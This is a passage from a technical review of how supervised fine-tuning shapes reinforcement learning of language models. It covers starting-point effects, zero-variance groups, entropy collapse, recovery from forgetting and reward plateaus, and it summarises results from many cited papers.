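With Proximal SFT, both models started RL about a point behind their standard SFT counterparts in mathematics and finished about a point ahead. The differences outside mathematics were larger. After RL, Llama averaged 62.0 on general tests when it started from Proximal SFT and 53.2 when it started from standard SFT. That gap of nearly nine points already existed before RL, so it reflects damage from standard SFT that the gentler method avoided.

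Output prediction gave a more mixed result. The 8B model became somewhat less reliable on single attempts but solved 24 of the 89 tasks within 16 attempts, compared with 21 from the standard start. The published error estimates cover variation between attempts but not between training runs, so a difference of three tasks could be chance. The 4B model also did better on an unrelated code-editing test, with a pass@1 of 13.9% after RL against 9.7% from the standard start, although it had been slightly behind before RL.

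The extra variety was mostly in the later parts of commands, where the agent chooses arguments, flags and file paths. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling more randomly from the standard model did not make up for the useful alternatives it had lost. When they raised its temperature until its entropy matched that of the more varied model, none of its pass@k scores changed by more than 0.7 points.

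They also found that the 8B model trained on terminal output moved less from its starting point during RL, as measured by KL divergence. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, small changes in the weights accompanied poor improvement. KL divergence and weight change are different measures, but the contrast suggests that a model can move little either because it is stuck or because it doesn't need to move far.

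The largest effect of a changed starting point comes from Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, who trained models to call software tools over several turns. They worried that SFT on successful episodes alone makes rollouts too similar. If the model takes the demonstrated action with probability at least e^(−ε) at each of T steps, then all G rollouts in a group follow the demonstration with probability at least

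$$e^{-GT\epsilon}$$

With a probability of 99.9% per step, ten steps and eight rollouts, this comes to 92%. Such groups have zero variance.

The alternative SFT includes failed episodes as well as successful ones, with a marker in the prompt for high or low reward, so that the model learns to produce either kind on request. This change alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after plain GRPO from 48.75% to 73.75%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 35.00% to 46.25%. Sampling both markers within each group during RL further raised Qwen's accuracy to 85.00%. Using the markers in RL without first teaching them in SFT didn't help either model.

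The test seems to have had only about 80 tasks, but a 25-point gain means about 20 more tasks solved, which is unlikely to be luck. The reason for the gain is less certain. The model may simply have learned from the failures in the new SFT data, which the standard data lacked. Higher entropy can't explain the gain, because the model with the better start had slightly lower entropy early in RL (0.029 against 0.037). The theorem doesn't fit either, because it describes a model that almost always succeeds, and this one scores below 50%, at least on the test tasks.

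### RL with and without SFT

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues asked whether RL needs SFT at all. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints during training. They then trained each checkpoint with RL alone, with SFT alone, and with SFT followed by RL. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on both pass@1 and pass@32 once the model had been pre-trained on 10 billion tokens.

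In the full pipeline, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and RL then lowered it slightly while raising pass@1. Direct RL raised both. The slight fall in pass@32 doesn't make the full pipeline worse, since both routes ended at about the same level. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing often blamed on RL comes largely from the SFT before it. That goes too far, because Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall when they applied RL directly to base models. The results may differ because Yue and colleagues used a much larger k, or because Bansal and colleagues used a weak 1-billion-parameter model, which still had many problems it could learn to solve.

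SFT helped more on harder problems. On MATH, direct RL trailed SFT followed by RL at every stage of pre-training. A model with 4 billion parameters showed the same gap. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training narrowed its gap. With about 23 worked solutions per GSM8K problem instead of one, SFT alone gave a higher pass@32 than either direct RL or SFT followed by RL.

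Whether SFT helps can also depend on the RL algorithm. In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on signal-processing problems. Under GRPO, the model scored 34.5% without SFT and 34.4% with it. Under GMPO, a variant less sensitive to extreme changes in single tokens, SFT raised the score from 34.6% to 39.1%.

### Too few correct answers

If SFT is too short, the model may almost never produce a correct answer in a form that the checker can parse. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 32 rollouts has a 97% chance of containing no successes, so a batch of 512 prompts has only about 16 groups with any. More SFT is the natural remedy, because its gradient doesn't vanish when correct answers are rare.

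Bansal and colleagues' earliest checkpoints came close to this situation. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems. RL raised this to about 18% with some random seeds and failed with others. A successful run and a failed run had nearly identical training rewards, but the failed run's validation reward never got above 10%, which came from partial credit for correct formatting, and its pass@32 fell. Partial credit can make rewards differ within a group even when every answer is wrong, but then the model learns only the format. By 10 billion tokens, whether RL succeeded no longer depended on the seed.

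Bansal and colleagues also tried larger groups on problems that their fully pre-trained model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Groups of 5 and 64 led to similar final accuracy, but training with groups of 64 took fewer problems and more computation to get there.

### What to measure before RL

The most useful check is to sample answers to the training prompts with the same format, temperature and checker that RL will use. Sampling 64 answers for each of 500 prompts gives 32,000 answers, about as many as two steps of Bansal and colleagues' RL runs. From each prompt's success rate, the developer can calculate the chance of a zero-variance group, then average it over the prompts. A prompt with no successes in 64 attempts may still have a success rate of up to 4.6% (at 95% confidence), so it may still be useful for training.

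The same samples can be used to calculate pass@64, which can then be used to rank checkpoints. If the checkpoints come from the same SFT dataset, Kang and colleagues recommend first discarding any that has both a lower score and a higher generalisation loss than another checkpoint. It also makes sense to read some of the correct answers to see whether they use different methods, because entropy doesn't distinguish useful variety from noise.

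Plasticity is harder to measure in advance. Gradient norm was misleading in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and a short trial of RL can be too, since the models trained with Proximal SFT improved slowly at first but later overtook the others. Kang and colleagues suggest running RL in full on a few checkpoints, then using the results to fit a line that predicts the other checkpoints' final scores from pass@64 or generalisation loss. If correct answers are rare, the trial runs need several seeds and a held-out test, because the training reward may look the same whether or not the model is learning the task.

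## What the first reinforcement learning steps change

In several experiments, early RL quickly reduced the number of badly formatted and overlong answers. RL can also restore some of the ability that SFT damaged, but most of the evidence for this comes from the end of RL runs, so it shows little about how fast the recovery happens.

### Format, length and habits

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, used RL to train agents that do household tasks in a text game or shop on a simulated website. In the first steps, the share of valid actions rose quickly and soon levelled off, while entropy fell. Pre-training text contains a good deal about shopping but seldom the exact syntax for calling a particular tool. Many early failures therefore come from badly formed calls, and correcting them quickly earns reward. Extra training before RL shortened this phase, because the model had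 already learned the format.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compared a model rewarded only for the format of its mathematical answers with one rewarded for correctness. The two improved equally for the first 15 steps, and the paper attributes about 85% of the improvement in this period to format. The format-only model then barely improved, even after 100 steps.

After thorough SFT, RL may have little of this left to fix. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), RL first made a base Llama model's predictions more certain on routine steps. A Llama model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek's solutions skipped that phase and explored different overall strategies from the start.

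SFT on long worked solutions can itself cause excess length. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes RL on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from such solutions. At the start of training, roughly 40% of its answers were cut off by a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because fewer answers hit the limit. Accuracy among finished answers fell sharply, then began to rise slowly. Part of that fall may have occurred because the answers that newly fit within the limit were probably for harder problems. Either way, the early rise in reward didn't reflect better reasoning.

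The SFT data affects how much excess length RL removes. *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different sets of solutions. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, RL cut the share of unfinished answers from 71% to 2% for one set and from 82% to 45% for another. A tight length limit can also remove useful reasoning. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), a limit of 8,192 tokens lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a limit of 4,096 lowered accuracy on AIME by 9.7 points. Answers often get shorter early in RL even without a length penalty, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that they tend to lengthen again later.

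RL can also erase a verbal habit. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) used SFT to plant a marker word in a model's answers. After 400 RL steps, the word's rate in finished answers had fallen to 0.03% of its earlier level, while accuracy had risen from 43.9% to 68.2%. Because the rate counts only finished answers, the drop isn't just a result of RL removing overlong ones. A matching model with a different planted word reached 66.6%, so the improvement didn't depend on the word.

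Some kinds of error also disappear before others. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) examined the 20 problems on which a 7-billion-parameter model improved most, where RL cut the number of wrong answers from 1,378 to 480. Among the remaining wrong answers, factual errors were much rarer than before, and most errors were mathematical. SFT on the same subject had a similar effect, so this pattern isn't specific to RL. Because these were the most improved problems, the overall reduction is also larger than it would be on a typical set.

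### The rising stage

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* calls the rapid improvement at the start of an RL run the rising stage. Entropy drops during this stage, and the researchers looked for the source by separating correct from incorrect answers at each step. Incorrect answers had higher entropy, and it fell much faster than in correct answers. Entropy fell fastest for tokens that appeared only in incorrect answers. Many of the tokens that lost entropy were junk, such as stray word fragments, while digits, brackets and mathematical symbols became more common. Missing or repeated boxes around the final answer, garbled or repetitive text, and switches into Chinese all became rarer.

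The paper concludes that penalties for wrong answers provide an important part of the early learning signal. This is plausible, but the entropy of wrong answers also had more room to fall, and rewarding correct answers also makes junk less likely. Training one model only on the rewards and another only on the penalties would show how much each contributes. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), an earlier version of the work, identifies the model as Qwen2.5-7B, apparently with no SFT before reinforcement learning. A model that had just been through SFT would probably have less junk to remove.

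### Ability outside the training task

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered scores for general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding other languages, by an average of 33.2 points. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested whether RL reverses such losses. "OOD" (out-of-distribution) means unlike the training data.

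The main task is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. From 5, 4, 10 and 7, for example, it can make (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test they count as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that has learned only the training rule fails. A second task trains the model to navigate by compass directions and tests it on left and right. A third trains it to find the rank of a matrix and tests it on finding a determinant.

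The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, saved many checkpoints, and started RL from different ones. In the card game, SFT had almost eliminated format errors by checkpoint 50. OOD accuracy peaked soon afterwards, at checkpoint 140 for LLaMA and 120 for Qwen, and then declined. In one run, accuracy under the training rule rose from 24.8% at checkpoint 100 to 76.1% at checkpoint 1,200, while OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 4.7%. The loss on held-out problems with the training rule kept improving, so it could not be used to detect the drop in OOD accuracy.

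RL recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from certain checkpoints. For LLaMA, trained with PPO, these were between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. The table shows part of a similar experiment with Qwen and GRPO.

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before → after RL | OOD rule, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% → 20.6% | 19.7% → 16.7% |
| 500 | 32.1% → 32.9% | 15.4% → 18.4% |
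| 800 | 46.6% → 47.7% | 14.1% → 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% → 63.3% | 13.7% → 16.2% |
| 1,300 | 60.7% → 57.3% | 18.0% → 8.6% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% → 73.1% | 12.8% → 9.8% |

The test has 234 problems, which gives each OOD score a standard error of about 2.5 points, so any single row is weak evidence. But RL raised OOD accuracy from all eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100 and lowered it from all five between 1,200 and 1,600, a pattern unlikely to be due to chance. The best score after RL only equalled the best score during SFT.

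Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the balance of successes and failures. For LLaMA, RL worked when the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the problems under the training rule. The Qwen results don't fit this explanation. RL helped from checkpoints 400 to 700, where the model solved only 32% to 35%, and did harm from checkpoint 1,200 onwards, where it solved 61% to 68%. The paper also mentions that long SFT reduces variety, which fits the late failures better.

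Scores on general benchmarks recovered unevenly. LLaMA's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 44 to 32 during SFT and returned to 44 after RL. Its CommonsenseQA score fell from 81 to 62 and recovered only to 69. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, its score fell from 46 to 36 and rose only to 37.

RL alone doesn't protect a model's other abilities. When Jin and colleagues applied 400 steps of GRPO to Qwen without SFT, its GPQA score fell from 33.9 to 15.2 and its safety score from 74.5 to 6.5. They also report that running RL for longer after SFT lowers accuracy under both rules of the card game.

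### What happens in the weights

Jin and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix M as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of V and U are input and output directions, called singular vectors. The numbers in Σ, the singular values, set how strongly the matrix links each input direction to its output direction. The researchers took the model at the end of SFT and swapped in the singular values from the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy. This had almost no effect, but swapping in that checkpoint's singular vectors had a large effect. In LLaMA, OOD accuracy recovered when they restored the vectors in the first 10 and last 5 layers. Qwen was much less sensitive.

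The contrast between vectors and values is weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning changed the singular values by at most about 0.005. Putting back the old vectors therefore almost restores the old matrix, and would restore the old behaviour too. The results for individual layers are more informative, as are those from a modified form of SFT that blocks changes along each matrix's strongest directions. At checkpoint 800, the modified SFT gave an OOD accuracy of 11.5%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary SFT, with no loss under the training rule. At most later checkpoints, its advantage was about 3 percentage points.

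These results explain the loss of accuracy late in SFT better than they explain its recovery during RL. In the matrix the researchers plotted, the singular vectors were rotated about as far from their starting positions after RL as before it. The model's internal representations moved further from those of the best SFT checkpoint during RL, even as its accuracy recovered. RL therefore seems to have reached a similar score in a different way, rather than simply undoing the late part of SFT.

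Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, compared output probabilities instead. They measured each model's distance from three reference models: the base model, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, and two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The distance reflects how much a model's probabilities differ from the reference model's for the tokens in 1,024 of the reference model's answers. SFT moved the model far from the base model. RL then moved it part of the way back, while its average mathematics score rose from 47.3 to 52.5. The prompts were all mathematical, so the measurement doesn't show whether general abilities returned.

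The first RL steps can also make a model worse. When Fu and colleagues ran 350 steps of SFT followed by 150 of RL, performance dipped at the start of RL before it improved. They suggest that RL made the model forget some of what it had just learned from the examples.

### Recovery from corrupted examples

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, deliberately damaged a model. They collected wrong solutions from OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, and sorted the mistakes into six types: a miscalculation, an invented number, a wrong operator, a number in the wrong place, an unnecessary step and a missing step. A program then inserted one type of mistake into correct GSM8K solutions and recalculated everything that followed.

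The corrupted examples varied in the type of mistake, its position, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. The share of corrupted examples ranged from 10% to 100%. These variations and a clean baseline produced 361 SFT models, which all then went through the same RL on uncorrupted problems.

After SFT on clean examples, the model solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts. When every example was corrupted, models averaged 13.8%, and the worst solved almost nothing. After RL, they averaged about 60% at every level of corruption, and no model finished more than 1.8 points behind the clean baseline. Scores before and after RL were uncorrelated, which is unsurprising because the final scores barely differed.

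Misra and colleagues ran RL for 40,000 steps and compared the final scores, so this recovery wasn't necessarily early. The worst SFT model solved about 0.04% of problems within two attempts. At that rate, with eight rollouts per step, it would produce a correct answer about once in 600 steps, so it presumably improved slowly at first. Some of the damage may also have been superficial, because SFT did the most harm when the examples had correct reasoning and only the final answer was wrong. A model trained on those examples may still reason well, in which case RL would only have to teach it to report its result.

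Misra and colleagues also tried SFT on eight three-line examples containing false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. These could teach the layout of an answer but no arithmetic. RL then brought the model to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when RL followed SFT on the full clean dataset and 35.0% without any SFT. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%. False sums are unlikely to teach more than true ones, so final scores probably vary a lot between runs. Still, nearly all the runs that began with layout-only examples beat full SFT, which suggests this model mainly needed SFT to learn the format.

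### Smoothing or sharpening

RL might be lowering entropy without repairing anything, by concentrating probability on answers the model already favoured, as it did with routes A and B in the toy example. Researchers call this sharpening.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared published models before and after RL. They sampled 256 answers to each competition problem and grouped those with similar text. RL after SFT reduced the number of distinct wrong answers, as expected when a model makes fewer mistakes. It also reduced the number of distinct correct answers, even though a more accurate model produces more correct answers. Some of this may reflect more uniform wording, because the grouping compares characters. The researchers also sorted sentences by type of reasoning step. RL concentrated reasoning on fewer types, while SFT spread it more evenly.

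*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* contains a similar comparison on 60 AIME problems, with up to 640 attempts at each. RL after SFT didn't improve pass@k, and the RL model failed every attempt on more problems than the SFT model did. The two sets of unsolved problems only partly overlapped, so the RL model solved some problems that the SFT model never solved.

The first RL steps can smooth a model's behavior and sharpen its output distribution at the same time. RL makes valid formatting more consistent, brings overlong answers under the limit, and can even out large differences between SFT checkpoints. It also concentrates next-token probabilities and narrows the range of correct solutions. Entropy alone can't separate these effects, and it can miss changes in strategy. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's token entropy stayed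 almost flat while the variety of its strategies increased.

### New or recovered ability

Most of the early gains seem to come from better use of abilities the model already had. Correcting the format lets the checker accept answers that the model could already produce, and Jin and colleagues' models rarely exceeded their best OOD scores from SFT. The corrupted-SFT experiment is less clear, because RL took the models well past the 43.6% that clean SFT had achieved. But much of the difference between starting points was in reliability. After RL, the model trained without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems within 32 attempts, and every other starting point scored less than 10 points higher.

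*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides better evidence of new ability. It uses an artificial system of rewriting rules, in which researchers can check every step a model takes. RL first strengthened the basic steps that the model had learned in training. The model only later began to combine several steps into one valid move that it had never seen as a single step. On the hardest problems, the basic steps alone took too many tokens, and these combined moves made solutions short enough to fit within the limit.

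## Why reward stops rising

Most of the improvement in an RL run usually comes early. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from training 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps produced 76% of the total gain in validation performance, and the first 800 produced more than 93%.

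Different causes can produce the same flat reward curve. The model may have stopped trying different answers, its prompts may no longer separate good answers from bad ones, or a better strategy may be spreading too slowly to notice. Each cause has a different remedy, and trying the remedy is often the best way to test for the cause.

### Too little variety

In Cui and colleagues' runs, entropy fell on much the same schedule as accuracy rose, with 73% of the fall in the first 200 steps. They found that one formula linked accuracy R to entropy H in every run:

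$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. As entropy H falls, accuracy rises at a rate of a·e^H per unit of entropy. The maximum predicted accuracy is b − a, reached when entropy is zero.

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. Accuracy is then 30% at an entropy of 0.7, 43% at 0.3 and 49% at 0.05, with a ceiling of 50%. The accuracy gained per unit of entropy lost only halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, so progress stops mainly because the model has almost no entropy left to lose.

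When Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of their Qwen2.5 runs, it predicted the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Switching between three RL algorithms didn't change the curve. But all the main runs applied RL directly to base models, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and data have shown different entropy patterns.

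To explain the fall in entropy, Cui and colleagues use the same small softmax model as before. For a step size η, one update changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

where π(a) is the probability of answer a and A(a) is its advantage. Entropy falls when the likelier answers tend to be the better ones, and it can rise when they are worse. In the earlier example with routes A and B, the wrong answer starts out as the most common, so the first update raises entropy slightly, from 0.943 to 0.953. By the second update, route A is the most common answer and entropy starts to fall.

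In a real GRPO run, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher for easy prompts than for hard ones. A few tokens accounted for much of it. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

This suggested two remedies. Clip-Cov leaves a tiny random sample of high-covariance tokens out of each update. KL-Cov keeps such tokens in the update but penalises changes in their probability. Compared with plain GRPO, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. After entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov.

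Other ways of preserving entropy worked less well. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities, had almost no effect at low weights and made entropy explode at a high weight. An intermediate weight kept entropy steady but didn't beat the other settings. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy steady, but it lowered accuracy.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. The bonus's weight grew for as long as entropy stayed below that level. Entropy fell sharply at first, then returned to its starting level and fluctuated around it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of ordinary GRPO, which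 had climbed quickly and then levelled off.

With a and b fixed, Cui and colleagues' formula predicts no improvement at constant entropy. They claim it only for runs without entropy control, so the result doesn't contradict their fits. But the result shows that accuracy can rise without a matching loss of entropy, at least in this one model.

Jin, Gao and colleagues found a strong negative rank correlation between entropy and accuracy only on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at −0.89. The correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks and was 0.63 on a test of following instructions. These results also count against a fixed trade-off, which would make entropy and accuracy move in opposite directions on every test.

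Some of the fall in entropy comes from the training settings. When Jin, Gao and colleagues made more updates from each batch of rollouts, entropy fell faster and training reward rose, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than a point and pass@64 declined. Raising the upper clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented the fall in entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that limiting how far probabilities can rise lowers entropy, while limiting how far they can fall raises it.

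*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. The evidence that lost variety caused a plateau is therefore strongest when entropy is near zero and a method such as KL-Cov makes accuracy rise again.

### Too few useful prompts

A model can vary its answers and still learn nothing from them if they all earn the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. Of the 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced groups with zero reward variance. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

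These appear to be shares of groups as well as of steps. The wasted answers contained just over 46 million tokens. If each affected step had one group of eight answers, that is about 580 tokens per answer, a plausible length for a MATH solution.

The increase in useless groups looks too small to cause a plateau by itself. The share of useful groups fell from 46.4% to 38.2%, a relative drop of less than a fifth. More than half the groups were already useless at the start, when models usually improve fastest. The log also doesn't distinguish groups whose answers were all right from those whose answers were all wrong.

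He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call the share of zero-variance groups in a batch the advantage collapse rate (ACR). They averaged it over the first 100 steps of 245 training runs and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500. The best-fitting line was

$$\text{accuracy} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{ACR}$$

The fitted line predicts a final accuracy of 45.5% for a run with an early collapse rate of 20%, and 33.6% for a run with a rate of 60%. It explains 62% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. Larger models generally had lower collapse rates and higher accuracy, so part of the correlation probably reflects model ability.

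Replacing the useless groups is a more direct test. *DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If 60% of groups have zero variance, a batch of 100 useful groups takes about 250 attempts. If 95% do, it takes about 2,000. Dynamic sampling therefore keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, but the number of attempts grows rapidly as informative prompts run out. Yu, Li and colleagues describe GRESO, which reduces this sampling by using past rewards to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skipping them.

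He et al. compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 500 steps, with three random seeds. The last row shows their own method, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO).

| Method | MATH accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Rollout cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0% | 65.3% | 1.0× |
| Drop zero-variance groups | 67.1% | 66.2% | 1.0× |
| Dynamic sampling | 68.3% | 65.8% | 1.8× |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 69.7% | 1.0× |

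Dynamic sampling raised the MATH score by 3.3 points but required 80% more sampling, and its gain on GSM8K was well within the margin of error. Dropping the useless groups without replacing them raised the MATH score by 2.1 points, although it gave the model no new information. This may be because averaging over fewer answers made each update larger.

AVSPO keeps the zero-variance groups and adds made-up rewards to them. These rewards affect only the mean and standard deviation used to calculate the advantages. The method adds them when the collapse rate exceeds a threshold that adapts during training, and adds more when the rate is higher. At a collapse rate of 40%, a group of eight gets six made-up rewards. If the real answers are all correct, the made-up rewards are spaced evenly between 1 and 0, and each real answer gets an advantage of +0.73. If they are all wrong, the made-up rewards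 are small positive numbers, and each real answer gets −0.73.

AVSPO makes every sampled answer to a prompt more likely when all of them are right, and less likely when all of them are wrong. It doesn't rank the answers within either group. Making the wrong answers less likely seems more useful. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, plain GRPO reached 58.6% on MATH-500. Applying AVSPO only to all-right groups raised this to 60.8%, applying it only to all-wrong groups raised it to 63.2%, and applying it to both raised it to 67.2%.

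Across six Qwen2.5 models, AVSPO beat GRPO's accuracy by about 4 to 6 points on average and cut the collapse rate from 28–45% to 11–18%. The drop in the collapse rate is weaker evidence than the accuracy gain. When AVSPO was applied only to groups whose answers were all correct, the share of such groups fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, even though reinforcing correct answers should make such groups more common. He et al. may have counted the groups after adding the made-up rewards, in which case much of the drop follows automatically from adding them.

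Five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K after AVSPO than before any RL. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, fell from 80.2% to 49.8% with GRPO and to 59.3% with AVSPO. On this test, AVSPO mostly reduced the accuracy lost in training. The runs were short, with 500 steps on 500 problems, so they provide little evidence about plateaus that last for thousands of steps.

Adding more prompts of the same kind may not help much. Jin, Gao and colleagues got about the same performance from roughly 600 training problems as from 17,000. A model that already reliably solves its training prompts needs harder ones to keep improving.

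### A better strategy that spreads slowly

Reward can also level off while the model is moving towards a better way of solving problems. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in models given a short stage of SFT. They sorted the models' answers by reasoning pattern, such as checking each step of a calculation or checking only at the end. RL shifted the models towards the patterns that succeeded most often, but the success rate of each pattern often changed little, especially in a simple arithmetic game.

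Their theory treats an answer as two choices. The model first picks a pattern and then carries it out, with a success rate that stays fixed during training. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy chooses pattern r with probability

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(r) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{\,p(r)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model and p(r) is the pattern's success rate. If β is 0.1, a pattern that succeeds 90% of the time gains a factor of 2.7 over one that succeeds 80% of the time. At 0.001, a more typical value, the factor is e^100. The best pattern therefore wins in the end almost regardless of how rare it was at the start.

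The wait can be very long, though. Suppose a model uses three patterns:

| Pattern | Starting share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 90% |
| Second-best | 70% | 80% |
| Poor | 25% | 10% |

The overall success rate is 63%, so both good patterns are above average. Under the update rule from the small softmax model, the second-best pattern's score initially rises almost nine times as fast as the best one's. With a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, reward climbs to 78% in roughly 20 steps and then stays close to 80% for several hundred. During this plateau, the best pattern's share falls below 2% before starting to recover. The best pattern eventually takes over, and reward approaches 90%.

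Chen and colleagues use the term "entanglement stage" for the period in which the second-best pattern holds back the best one. They prove an upper limit on how long this stage can last. The limit grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern's starting share shrinks, but the actual wait may be much shorter.

Training avoids the entanglement stage if the model's overall success rate at the start of RL already exceeds that of every pattern except the best. SFT can do this by showing the model more examples of the best pattern. If the starting shares were 60%, 35% and 5%, the overall success rate would be 82.5%. The second-best pattern's success rate would then be below the overall rate, so RL would reduce its share from the first step.

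Chen and colleagues ran RL on long arithmetic problems, using models fine-tuned on different mixtures of patterns. One model quickly settled on the best pattern, while another did poorly at first and took much longer to settle on it. This is fairly direct evidence that a period of slow progress can end without a change of method, although the task was simple and had only a few patterns.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* makes a related argument about single tokens. In its toy example, a common answer gets a moderate reward, a rare answer gets a higher one and a third gets none. Training first shifts probability from the zero-reward answer to the common one. Once the zero-reward answer has nearly disappeared, the common answer's reward is below average, and probability shifts from it to the rare answer.

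This reversal requires the rare answer to get a higher reward, so it can't happen between two correct answers, such as routes A and B, if a right-or-wrong checker gives both the same reward. The argument applies better to strategies, because a rare strategy can get a higher average reward by succeeding more often.

One paper proposes training only on answers with below-average rewards. Lowering the probability of one answer spreads that probability over the others, including rare ones. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 66.7% of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% after ordinary GRPO, a difference of six problems. Pass@1 was nearly the same, at 9.5% and 9.2% respectively, and the two methods tied on AIME 2024 at 256 attempts. The method may keep more strategies available for a longer training run, but these results don't show that it ends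 a plateau.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* found small gains on a plateau, and these came from very few tokens. More than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 in an update. Numbers and mathematical symbols were, by a small margin, the most common type among the tokens whose probability changed most.

These findings give some reason to train for longer before concluding that a model has reached its limit. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* reports a similar argument from the developers of ProRL, a method for long RL runs, who say that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before new strategies have had time to develop. ProRL also periodically resets the reference model and the optimizer, so the resets may contribute as much to progress late in its runs as the extra time does. Sometimes a simpler change helps, as in the run described earlier,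 where accuracy rose again once the researchers stopped lowering the learning rate.

### What the shape of the curve reveals

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, describe the whole reward curve with the equation for a weight on a damped spring. The final reward is the spring's resting position, and the optimizer's momentum gives the weight its inertia. Starting from reward R₀, the predicted curve is

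$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

where R∞ is the plateau and ω sets the speed. If ω is 0.01 per step, the run covers 26% of the distance to the plateau in 100 steps, 80% in 300 and 96% in 500. It starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

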